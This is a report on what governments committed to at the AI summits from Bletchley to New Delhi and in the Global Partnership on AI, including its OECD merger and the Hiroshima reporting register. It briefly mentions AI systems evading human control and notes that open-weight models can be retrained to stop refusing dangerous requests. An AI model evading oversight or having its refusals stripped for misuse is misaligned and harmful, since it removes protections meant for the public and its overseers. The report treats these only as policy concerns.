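# What governments have committed to at the AI summits and in the Global Partnership on AI

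## The AI summits and the Global Partnership on AI in outline

Governments have been meeting at a series of international summits on artificial intelligence since November 2023, when the British government hosted the first at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and a fifth will take place in Geneva in June 2027. At each of the four so far, a group of governments endorsed a joint text on the benefits and dangers of AI and what they intended to do about them.

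The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is older than the summits and runs alongside them. Fifteen founding members launched it in 2020, and it now works jointly with the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Ministers from GPAI's member countries also adopt joint declarations. No government took on a duty in international law by endorsing any of these summit or GPAI texts. Their significance depends on what each government promised, how the promise was worded, and what the government then did.

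### A travelling summit and a standing body

The summits have no membership, no fixed timetable and no set procedure for choosing hosts. Each host invites the guests and chooses the themes. At Bletchley, the UK government (2023) confirmed South Korea and France as the next hosts. In New Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host the next summit, with the United Arab Emirates to follow in 2028, as Swissinfo (2026) reported.

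Shortly before the Paris meeting, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, proposed a regular schedule, a narrower agenda and a more transparent way of naming hosts. They thought the early interval of six to nine months might suit the speed of AI development, but doubted that heads of state could keep meeting that often. The gaps have since grown. A year passed between Paris and New Delhi, and the next summit opens in Geneva sixteen months after New Delhi, on 21 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office.

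Britain called its summit the AI Safety Summit, France called its the AI Action Summit and India called its the AI Impact Summit. Over the same period, the agenda widened from the dangers of the most advanced models to include jobs, energy use and economic development.

| Summit | Host | Main texts | Official number of endorsers | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Russia (also absent from the Seoul and Paris texts) |
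| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | Seoul Declaration, with a Statement of Intent as its annex; Seoul Ministerial Statement; Frontier AI Safety Commitments (companies) | Declaration and annex: 10 countries and the EU. Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU | China (all the government texts); Brazil and Ireland (both had endorsed at Bletchley) |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on the first list | United States, United Kingdom |
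| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration; New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (companies) | 90 countries, the EU and one UN fund | Nigeria, South Africa, Türkiye, Pakistan |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Still to come | – | – |

Counts in the press often differ from those in the table, mostly because governments signed late or because a reporter counted organisations along with countries. The first list for Paris, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published under the English text, has 60 names, while CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, counts 61 countries and regional blocs. For New Delhi, Nolan's (2026) *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* gives 88 countries and international organisations, the figure that circulated as the summit closed. The list from India's Ministry of External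 Affairs (2026) has since grown to 92 names, two of which are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), so more than two dozen attended without endorsing the declaration.

Eighteen countries and the EU appear on all four lists, using the longer Ministerial Statement for Seoul and the first list for Paris. The United States, China and Britain are not among them. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have endorsed the same summit text only twice, at Bletchley and in New Delhi, because China did not endorse the Seoul texts and the United States did not endorse the Paris one.

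Unlike the summits, GPAI has a settled membership, currently 46 countries and the EU. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, existing members must agree by consensus to admit a country, which then pays €20,000 a year. The OECD's secretariat supports GPAI's work, officials meet in a plenary twice a year, and ministers meet as the GPAI Council.

China is not a member of GPAI. Dennis and colleagues argue that China regards the OECD and the G7 as Western-led and does not accept them as legitimate forums for discussing global rules, whereas both China and the United States took part in the summits from the start. This largely explains why there are two tracks. Summits can include governments that would never join GPAI, but they last only a few days, while GPAI's committees continue to meet. The tracks overlapped on 20 February 2026, when GPAI's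 ministers met in New Delhi on the margins of the summit there, according to the OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026).

GPAI is short for the Global Partnership on AI, but officials and lawyers who work on the European Union's AI Act also use it for "general-purpose AI", meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. When they refer to a "GPAI provider", they mean a company such as OpenAI or Mistral. In this report, GPAI always means the partnership, and general-purpose AI appears in full.

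The name "New Delhi Declaration" can also refer to more than one document. GPAI's Council adopted declarations in New Delhi in December 2023 and July 2024, and OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists both between those of Tokyo (2022) and Belgrade (2024). The February 2026 summit text is a separate document with many more endorsers. Without a date, the name refers to the summit text.

### Who stands behind a text

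A summit produces four kinds of output: statements that governments endorse, summaries by the chair, pledges by companies, and side initiatives that only some participants join. These tend to come out within a day or two of one another and often refer to each other, so readers can easily credit a government with a promise it never made.

A joint statement lists the governments that accepted its wording, and its title matters little. In Seoul, eleven parties endorsed both a "Declaration" and an annexed "Statement of Intent". A day later, a larger group of ministers endorsed a "Ministerial Statement". The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three.

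A chair's summary, by contrast, commits only the chair. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), issued at the end of the meeting, opens by describing itself as a statement by the United Kingdom "in their capacity as Chair". China and the other governments present had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, but a sentence that appears only in the British summary is not evidence of their views. The account of GPAI's February 2026 meeting has the same standing because it comes from the co-chairs, the ministers of Singapore and South Korea.

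Companies make their own pledges, which governments publicise. In Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government presented the commitments as a world first because the signatories came from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe. In New Delhi, a group of Indian and foreign developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Nolan reports that they agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in under-represented languages. Governments refer to such pledges cautiously in their own texts. The leaders who met in Seoul, for example, wrote only that they "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments".

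Side initiatives include whoever wants to join. In Paris, France and two UN agencies led a Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable Artificial Intelligence. According to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025), the coalition had 91 partners at its launch, including 37 technology companies but only ten countries, while 58 countries signed the summit's joint statement.

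Joint statements sometimes describe side initiatives that only some signatories have started. The Paris text credits a new platform for public-interest AI to its "founding members", while the surrounding sentences use "we". A footnote in the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), names the nine founding governments: Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. The other signatories welcomed the platform but took on no obligations to it.

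### Frontier AI and open weights

The first summit was about "frontier AI". The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with narrower systems whose capabilities could cause comparable harm. The ministers in Seoul used the term throughout their passage on safety without defining it again. The Paris Statement and the New Delhi Declaration do not use it.

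The definition is relative, and it doesn't specify which date "today's" refers to. The usual reading, which applies here, is that it refers to the present, so the definition covers only the handful of models that are most advanced at any given moment. A model drops out once its rivals overtake it, even though it is no less capable than before. This is awkward because it excludes a model that is somewhat behind the leaders but still more capable than everything the governments had in view at Bletchley. If "today's" instead refers to November 2023, the definition covers more models every year.

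Many such models are open-weight. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how it responds. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, while others publish them as a file that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. People often call open-weight models "open-source", but that broader, disputed term usually also requires developers to release the code and information about the training data under a free licence.

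Publishing a model's weights changes what a government can ask of its developer. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts, fix faults or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this for the copies that other people hold, even if it takes down the download page. Those people can also train the model further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Any test or limit that depends on the developer must therefore be applied before release, because nobody can recall the copies if a dangerous ability is discovered later.

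The same permanence attracts many governments. At the New Delhi summit, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, argued that every public institution needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button" because a foreign provider might one day cut it off. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has that control over its copy, as does anyone else who has downloaded the model.

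### From "commit" to "take note"

Diplomats choose verbs carefully, so the verb in these texts is often the best guide to how much a government has taken on. From strongest to weakest, the main verbs are "commit", "resolve", "plan" or "intend", "encourage", "recognise" and "take note". This order is based on how much a signatory has to do under each verb, and it has no legal standing.

To commit is to promise, as when ministers in Seoul wrote that "we are committed to promoting AI education". To resolve is to declare a firm decision. It is the strongest verb in the Bletchley Declaration, where governments wrote that "we resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation". A government that plans or intends to do something describes what it expects to do but remains free not to do it. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, for example, ministers wrote that "we plan to share best practices and evaluation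 datasets, as appropriate".

When governments "encourage" something, they leave the task to others. At Bletchley they wrote, chiefly with developers in mind, "We encourage all relevant actors to provide context-appropriate transparency and accountability". When governments "recognise" something, they accept that it is true but do not commit to any action, as when the Seoul ministers wrote "We recognize our role to establish frameworks for managing risks". The weakest wording is "take note of", which governments use to confirm that a document exists and which, in diplomatic usage, signals neither approval nor disapproval. The New Delhi Declaration uses this phrase more than any other summit text, first in "we take note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI".

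Applying the scale to a whole document can reveal details that a summary would hide. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the phrase "we are committed" occurs four times, always in the parts on innovation and inclusivity. The part on safety, which covers chemical and biological weapons and models that evade human control, contains no commitment, only milder verbs such as "recognize", "encourage" and "plan". On its central point, the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, the ministers wrote "We plan to collaborate". Yet the UK government's press release announcing the result, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, included the line "27 nations commit to work together on severe AI risks".

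The strength of a promise also depends on what is being promised. In the closing lines of the New Delhi Declaration, the endorsers wrote, "We remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". That is the strongest verb on the scale, but its object is so vague that it is hard to think of anything a government could do that would break the promise.

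## The Global Partnership on AI, from 2020 to its merger with the OECD's work

Canada and France proposed GPAI in 2018, five years before the first AI summit, and then waited almost two years for the United States to join. By the spring of 2020, the Trump administration was the only G7 government that had not agreed to join, according to the Associated Press' *US Joins International AI Panel*. Bloomberg (2020) reported that one reason was concern that GPAI would clash with the OECD's existing framework. According to Omaar's *U.S. Global Leadership on AI a Welcome Development*, another was suspicion that European allies would use GPAI to push for aggressive regulation.

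The US administration changed its mind about joining because of China. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties. France had made a similar argument. Its digital affairs minister, Cédric O, had warned that an American refusal would help China export its authoritarian approach, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020).

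The G7's technology ministers launched the partnership at a virtual meeting on 28 May 2020, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). Most official accounts date the launch to 15 June, when all fifteen founders issued their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The founders were the G7 countries, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea and the European Union.

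In that statement the founders promised to support AI that respects human rights and democratic values "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI". The Recommendation, known as the OECD AI Principles, dates from May 2019 and was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Under it, those who build and use AI should pursue broadly shared benefits, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, keep their systems secure and safe, and be accountable for how those systems work. An OECD Recommendation has political weight but no legal force. According to the OECD, G20 leaders endorsed principles drawn from the Recommendation in June 2019, and the OECD updated its own text in 2024.

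So GPAI never needed to write principles. Its founders wanted it to put the existing ones into practice.

### The first model and its problems

GPAI began as a network of experts overseen by ministers. Each member nominated specialists from universities, companies and civil society, who sat in four working groups. *Holding GPAI Summit 2022 in Japan* (2022), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the groups' subjects as responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts, and a third was later added in Tokyo. The national governments paid for these centres directly. A small secretariat worked from the OECD's offices under an agreement between the OECD, Canada and France.

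GPAI mostly produced reports, guidance and pilot projects. Reviewing the year in Tokyo in November 2022, ministers singled out its work on pandemic response, climate change and data trusts, which are arrangements for managing data on behalf of the people it comes from. GPAI's data governance group also published a policy brief on data justice. According to Research ICT Africa's *Putting data justice into practice* (2022), that organisation produced the brief with IT for Change, and a session at the Tokyo summit then discussed how to get its recommendations into data policies.

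Adoption was the hard step, because GPAI could publish a recommendation but could not make a ministry adopt it. Its own ministers repeatedly raised the problem. In 2022 they asked for "greater alignment" between governments and the experts, and a year later they undertook to adopt relevant projects, though only in line with each country's own priorities. Money was also short, and the ministers at the Tokyo meeting invited members to help finance both the secretariat and a proposed common fund for projects.

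The OECD had meanwhile set up its own network of AI experts in 2020 and a working party on AI governance in 2022. The Tokyo ministers wrote that the working party "complements GPAI's project-based approach". That was true on paper, but in practice many of the same governments now supported two expert networks and two secretariats in one organisation. Washington had worried about this kind of overlap in 2020, although it came about in a different way.

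The agreement on hosting GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023, which forced a decision on what would follow. GPAI (2024) reports in the concept note for its merger with the OECD's work that members spent 2023 negotiating a replacement but failed to agree on one. They extended the old agreement by six months, to 30 June 2024, and eighteen of them formed a working group to find a permanent arrangement.

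The group met five times and proposed two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's AI programme and keep its name. The members' executive council chose the merger in March 2024. On 26 June it approved the final terms and sent them to ministers, who had two days to object. Ministers meeting in New Delhi announced the result on 3 July.

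The note justifies the merger by its savings. Members had been paying €54,000 a year towards the secretariat. Countries outside the OECD would now pay €20,000, and OECD countries would pay nothing extra because they already finance the OECD's core budget. These are small sums for a government, and the duplicated staff, committees and meetings were probably the greater burden. The merger was still an abrupt turn, because in December 2023 the same governments had reaffirmed, in GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), their dedication to strengthening its "independent and unique identity".

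### Who decides and who advises

The Plenary makes the merged partnership's decisions. Officials from every member sit on it as equals, whether or not their country belongs to the OECD. The Plenary adopts the work programme and its budget, approves reports for publication and admits new members. It acts by consensus, so one government can block any of these decisions. Business, trade unions, civil society and technical bodies attend and speak but take no part in the decisions.

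Between Plenary meetings, a smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's business, ideally every month, but makes no decisions. Some member governments sit on it alongside the outside groups and the three centres. The ministers' Council gives general direction and endorses what the Plenary has done. Under the concept note, the Council was expected to meet once a year and adopt a declaration each time, with the chairing country paying for the meeting.

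Advice comes from a single community of experts, formed from GPAI's old group and the OECD's network. Governments nominate most of its members, and the secretariat can invite others. The OECD now says the community has over 500 members.

For a typical report, the secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts and takes it to the Steering Group and then to the Plenary for comment. The secretariat then writes the full text, which the Plenary must approve before it can appear under the GPAI and OECD logos. A report that sharply criticised one member's policy would have trouble getting approved. Experts who want more freedom can publish under a separate "affiliated" brand, but they must first give members three weeks to comment on the proposal, and GPAI's budget does not pay for the work.

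India and Brazil can each veto a GPAI report, but their equal footing is also limited because they are not OECD members. The partnership works under the OECD's rules of procedure, and the OECD employs the staff and provides most of the funding from its core budget. The partnership's own budget ultimately forms part of the OECD's.

### Joining, and staying out

To join and remain a member, a country must pay an annual fee and meet three conditions. It must adhere to the OECD AI Principles, show that it plays an active part at home and abroad in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and be able to nominate experts who know enough to contribute. The government applies by writing to the secretariat and filling in a form, and it may take part in some meetings while members consider the application. If nobody objects, the country becomes a member by exchanging letters with the OECD.

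The merger was meant to bring in poorer countries. Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, said at the time that "Africa is a focus", according to Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024). Two countries have joined since. Malta's Ministry for the Economy announced Malta's accession on 13 February 2026 in *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), and Arab News reported Saudi Arabia's on 21 February in *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026). Neither country is poor, and Senegal remains the only African member. Saudi Arabia's admission also suggests that members interpret the human rights condition loosely, since the country is an absolute monarchy.

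China has not joined GPAI and is building its own organisation. On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai and signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which will be based there, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The 29 included Brazil and Serbia, both GPAI members, and Serbia had co-chaired GPAI the year before. Governments outside the OECD evidently see no need to choose between the two, so GPAI has to compete for the attention of the countries it says it wants.

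### Four declarations and a missing fifth

GPAI's ministers have adopted four declarations. All four use some form of "commit", the strongest verb on the scale that runs down to "take note", but the strength of each declaration also depends on what the ministers committed to.

| Declaration | What ministers committed to | What they put more weakly |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, November 2022 | The OECD AI Principles; involving business, unions and civil society; closer work with the OECD and UNESCO | Encouraged members to work with the experts; took note of the experts' recommendations |
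| New Delhi, December 2023 | Advancing safe and trustworthy AI at home; adopting relevant GPAI projects; publicising GPAI's work | Supported India's plans to share computing power and data; acknowledged risks such as disinformation and job losses |
| New Delhi, July 2024 | The OECD and UNESCO recommendations on AI; inclusive governance of the merged body; a single community of experts | Acknowledged the risks of advanced AI; noted the work that led to the merger |
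| Belgrade, December 2024 | More analysis and good practice on a long list of topics; further dialogue; meeting again in Bratislava | Called on others to engage; took note of other international efforts |

Nearly everything in the middle column concerns either principles the members had already accepted or the running of GPAI. GPAI's (2022) Tokyo text is typical. Ministers reaffirmed, welcomed and appreciated many things, but came closest to giving an instruction when they encouraged members to work closely with the experts.

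The December 2023 declaration goes furthest into domestic policy. Ministers affirmed their commitment to work "within our respective jurisdictions" for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including through regulation. But they promised only to "continue" working, and added "as appropriate", so a government that changed nothing could say it had complied.

GPAI's (2024) second New Delhi declaration, from July, mainly announces the merger. Its one promise that an outsider can check was to combine the two expert networks, and members kept it. GPAI's (2024) Belgrade declaration covers the most topics, from agriculture and biotechnology to intellectual property. Ministers committed to continue analysis and the development of best practices on all of them. They also confirmed that the body's official name was still GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

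Members had to negotiate even this mild wording. According to the official record of the Belgrade meeting (GPAI, 2024), someone suggested a reference to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. The chair left the reference out because members did not agree on it, although ministers had reaffirmed their commitment to that recommendation only five months earlier. They may have disagreed because the merger had since brought in OECD countries that had never belonged to GPAI. One delegation needed more time for approval at home, and the text counted as adopted only once every government had finished its procedures.

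The Belgrade ministers ended by "committing to meet again as this grouping in Bratislava". This is the easiest promise to check in the four texts, and they do not seem to have kept it, although the plans were well advanced. According to the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025), Slovakia told its EU partners in May 2025 that it would host a GPAI summit on 25 and 26 November, with a ministerial Council and a "Bratislava Declaration" for adoption. The agenda included computing power, investment, safety and open-source models.

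Bratislava did host a large AI meeting that week, but its subject was education. STVR's *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (2025) lists Slovakia's education ministry and the OECD as the organisers. According to Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, the forum consisted of a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD conference on education and skills. The OECD's list of GPAI declarations still ends with Belgrade. Neither the OECD nor Slovakia appears to have explained publicly what happened to the Council.

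Ministers next met in New Delhi in February 2026. They adopted no declaration, and the meeting produced only a co-chairs' summary. The summary (GPAI, 2026) lists work for the secretariat and the experts: live data on computing capacity and AI investment, further analysis of AI agents, a wider catalogue of open-source tools for trustworthy AI, and a "policy toolkit" to help economies worldwide benefit from AI. Countries outside GPAI are to help develop the toolkit. Officials have met more regularly than their ministers, and by June 2026 the Plenary had met five times in under two years.

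### The Hiroshima reports

The same summary mentions the most concrete project GPAI is now involved in, a public register in which companies describe how they manage the risks of their AI. The register grew out of the Hiroshima code of conduct, a list of eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, which the G7 drew up in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Because the code is voluntary, the G7 then asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether anyone followed it, as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains. The OECD launched the resulting questionnaire in February 2025.

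Each participating company answers questions under seven headings: how it identifies and evaluates risks; how it manages them and protects its systems from intrusion; what it tells the public; who inside the organisation is responsible and what happens after an incident; how it labels AI-generated content; what safety research it pays for; and what it does for wider human and global interests. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the company's name.

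The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* introduced the first 19 reports in April 2025, and the total for that year reached 25. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler second version with separate routes for companies that build models, companies that build applications on them and companies that only use them. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, which makes it easier to count how many companies report a given practice. By the end of November 2026 another 35 reports had brought the total on the OECD's register to 60. At least fifteen organisations have filed in both rounds.

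OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each reported twice, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, once. Ten of the 35 newer reports come from France and eight from Japan. Many of the organisations that have filed are not frontier AI developers. They include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a preparatory school in South Korea, which has filed twice. No Chinese developer has filed. Mistral, the leading French developer, was among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May to report under the new version, but it was not on the register six months later. The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September, but has since said that its next study will include those submitted by 15 January 2027, so Mistral still has time to be included, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

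The OECD does not review or verify companies' answers to the questionnaire, and warns that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) adds that neither the code nor the questionnaire is backed by binding law. A company risks some embarrassment if it publishes a false answer, but very little if it publishes a vague one. According to Observatorio Global, a research site at the Mexican university UDLAP, most companies in the first round described their practices in general terms with few figures, and the reports were hard to compare because companies could choose what to cover.

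People have nonetheless found uses for the reports. The OECD analysed the first 20 in *How are AI developers managing risks* and has begun a series on the second round, including a post on AI agents, *Governing agentic AI*. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says participating companies told the organisers that writing a report had helped them internally. Brookings, a Washington think tank that studied the first round, thinks business customers might also read the reports to compare suppliers, and policymakers might eventually read them to find benchmarks.

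The reports may prove most useful alongside binding law. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French safety organisation, compared the new questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, the Centre found that 80% of the questions concern matters the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, match at least partly. A company that has already assembled evidence for the EU rules can reuse much of it in its Hiroshima report, which is public.

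### How much influence GPAI has had

Critics have called GPAI weak from the start. On the day the United States joined, The Next Web wrote that the initiative had made little impact, that its recommendations would not be binding and that it could not regulate companies. Four years later, Science|Business judged that the merger had turned GPAI into "just another programme at the OECD", after weak support from the United States and little involvement by China.

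The first complaint is hard to dispute. Members only have to accept a set of non-binding principles, send experts and, if they are outside the OECD, pay a modest fee. The OECD publishes an index of countries' progress in applying the principles, but the merger's terms include no procedure for suspending a member that ignores them. GPAI's record contains no example of a government changing its policy because GPAI asked it to.

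Plonk defended the merger, arguing that it gave international work on AI policy "an institutional home". The OECD already helps governments write AI law. It tracks the AI policies of almost 70 countries in one database, so an official drafting a law can see what others have tried. The EU's AI Act, which is binding and carries heavy fines, and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI both define an "AI system" in terms very close to the OECD's. A definition decides which products a law covers, so the OECD's wording has real influence, even if few people notice it.

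The OECD deserves the credit, though, because it settled that definition in 2023, before the merger. GPAI's own expert groups have produced nothing comparable. The merger changed who takes part. India, Brazil and Senegal had no vote in the OECD when it wrote its definition, but they now sit in the body that must approve the partnership's reports.

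## The Bletchley Declaration and the international scientific report

Britain called the first AI summit because its government expected far more powerful models within a year and thought that even their developers might be unable to predict what they could do. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a UK government guide to the event, describes an agenda focused on two dangers. One was misuse, such as using an AI model to help with a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, in which an advanced system stops acting in line with human values and intentions.

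British officials deliberately left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation out of the summit's scope. They argued that national governments, the OECD, GPAI, the Council of Europe and the G7 were already working on such harms. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the officials wanted a narrow conversation about the most advanced models among countries from every region and income group, which no existing forum offered. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes three papers on the risks that the government published in the week before the summit, one of which drew on intelligence assessments.

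### Objections to the agenda and the guest list

Critics had objected to the word "frontier" months earlier. In July 2023 four AI companies launched an industry body and defined frontier models as those that "exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called this an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Taken literally, the companies' definition covers no existing model. The British wording, "match or exceed", includes the leading models of the day, which addresses Strait's objection about existing models but not his objection that the term is a moving target.

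Trade unions and campaign groups, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained that the summit left little place for the workers and communities that AI affects most.

The organisers replied that a focused discussion needed a small meeting. They planned for about 100 participants, and about 150 came, including some from civil society. For everyone else, they held online question sessions and four official events beforehand. The Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the technology trade association techUK hosted those events, so no union or campaign group ran one. On the narrow agenda, the UK government recorded in its chair's summary that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on present harms, and that participants wanted both tackled with the same urgency. It also announced an £80 million programme with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation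 and others to support responsible AI in Africa. The defence of the agenda is stronger than the defence of the guest list, because other bodies were working on the omitted subjects, whereas attending a seminar beforehand is a poor substitute for taking part in the summit.

### How China came to endorse the text

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, also had to defend inviting China. He said the week before the summit that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*. His predecessor Liz Truss had written to him that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, according to an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post.

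Sunak's two representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began talks with other governments in early September. The countries attending agreed to the Declaration on 1 November, the summit's first day, so most of the bargaining must have been done before the delegates arrived. The text may explain how China and the United States could both accept it. It refers twice to human rights but never to democracy, whereas GPAI's founders had tied their partnership to democratic values. It also leaves out military AI and the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it lets each country choose its own policies.

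Henshall (2023) reported in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, shared the stage with US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo at the opening session. Wu said Beijing was ready to increase collaboration to help build an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). He also asked for AI technologies to be available to the public on open-source terms.

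China said it attended a senior meeting on the second day, but Britain did not list it among the "like-minded" participants and it was missing from the official photograph, according to a Reuters story that plawiuk (2023) reposted as *China took part in leaders AI meeting*. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), that day's statement on testing models, does not name China either. China had therefore joined an agreement that a problem existed, while a smaller group of governments discussed practical work with the companies.

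The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, called the invitation politically difficult but correct, and credited Britain with acting as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. Its staff had worked with the British government on parts of the summit (Carnegie Endowment, 2023), so this assessment comes partly from a participant.

### What the governments promised

In its best-known sentence, the Declaration states outright that frontier models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". It names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The governments were less direct about deceptive content, where they only "note the potential for unforeseen risks". The agreement on frontier models was a real diplomatic result, given which governments endorsed it. But the Declaration gives no probability or date for the harm, and it does not oblige anyone to act if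 the danger grows.

The obligations are uneven. In the UK government's published text of the Bletchley Declaration, the word "resolve" appears four times, always about cooperation, dialogue or research.

| What the governments wrote | Who would act | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| They "resolve" to work together for safe, human-centric AI | Governments together | Any particular step |
| They "resolve" to cooperate more closely on frontier risks and bring in more countries | Governments together | Whether to act on the risks, which they would do only "as appropriate" |
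| They "resolve" to support an international network of research on frontier safety | Governments together | Its form and its budget |
| They "resolve" to sustain a global dialogue and continue safety research | Governments together | The timetable and the money |
| Their agenda "will focus on" building "respective risk-based policies" | Each government | The policies, which "may differ based on national circumstances" |
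| They "recognise" that countries should consider proportionate, pro-innovation regulation | Each government | Whether to regulate at all |
| They "affirm" that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | Companies | Which tests to run, and what counts as passing |
| They "encourage" openness about plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities | "All relevant actors", chiefly companies | What to publish, and when |

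The Declaration is firmer about developers' responsibility than about openness. It places the duty on developers and mentions safety testing and evaluations as ways to meet it. But a company that ran no tests would not breach the Declaration, because companies were not parties to it and the governments did not commit to making them test.

The agenda has two parts. In the first, governments will work together to identify the risks and build a common scientific understanding of them, which they will keep current as models improve. In the second, each government will build its own policies, collaborating with others "as appropriate". These policies can include more transparency from developers, ways of evaluating models, tools for testing them and more expertise within the state. The word "appropriate" appears nine times in the Declaration, usually where the text leaves a government or a company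 free to decide what to do. A country could say it had followed the second part whether it had passed a strict law or no law at all.

ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticized the lack of clear steps towards regulation. That is a fair description of the declaration, though a stricter text would probably have lost some of the signatories.

Participants discussed stronger measures, but these are recorded only in the chair's summary. Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others proposed that a developer should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, perhaps once the model passed a certain level of capability, and that governments should test models early in training. Participants also suggested limits on how often a model may fail and an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure.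 The summary does not name the governments or companies behind any of these ideas. Participants agreed to return to them at the next summits.

In the Declaration, the governments said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they did so in Seoul. They also resolved to bring in more countries, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Their support for shared research led to a much larger undertaking, the international scientific report.

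### How the scientific report is written

The plan for a scientific report appears in the chair's summary, not in the Declaration. Britain recorded in the summary that all the countries present had welcomed the plan. Thirty governments later nominated advisers, which supports that account.

Britain's science and technology department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the work. He chairs a group of independent writers, mostly from universities and research institutes. They review existing studies but do not recommend policies.

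Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which each nominates one person. In 2025 the American nominee came from the Commerce Department, the Chinese from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Japanese from Sony. For the first edition, the panel advised on the scope and later commented on the full draft. Outside specialists now read early drafts, and the panel then comments on a combined version, along with companies, civil society organisations and a group of senior researchers. The writers decide which comments to accept.

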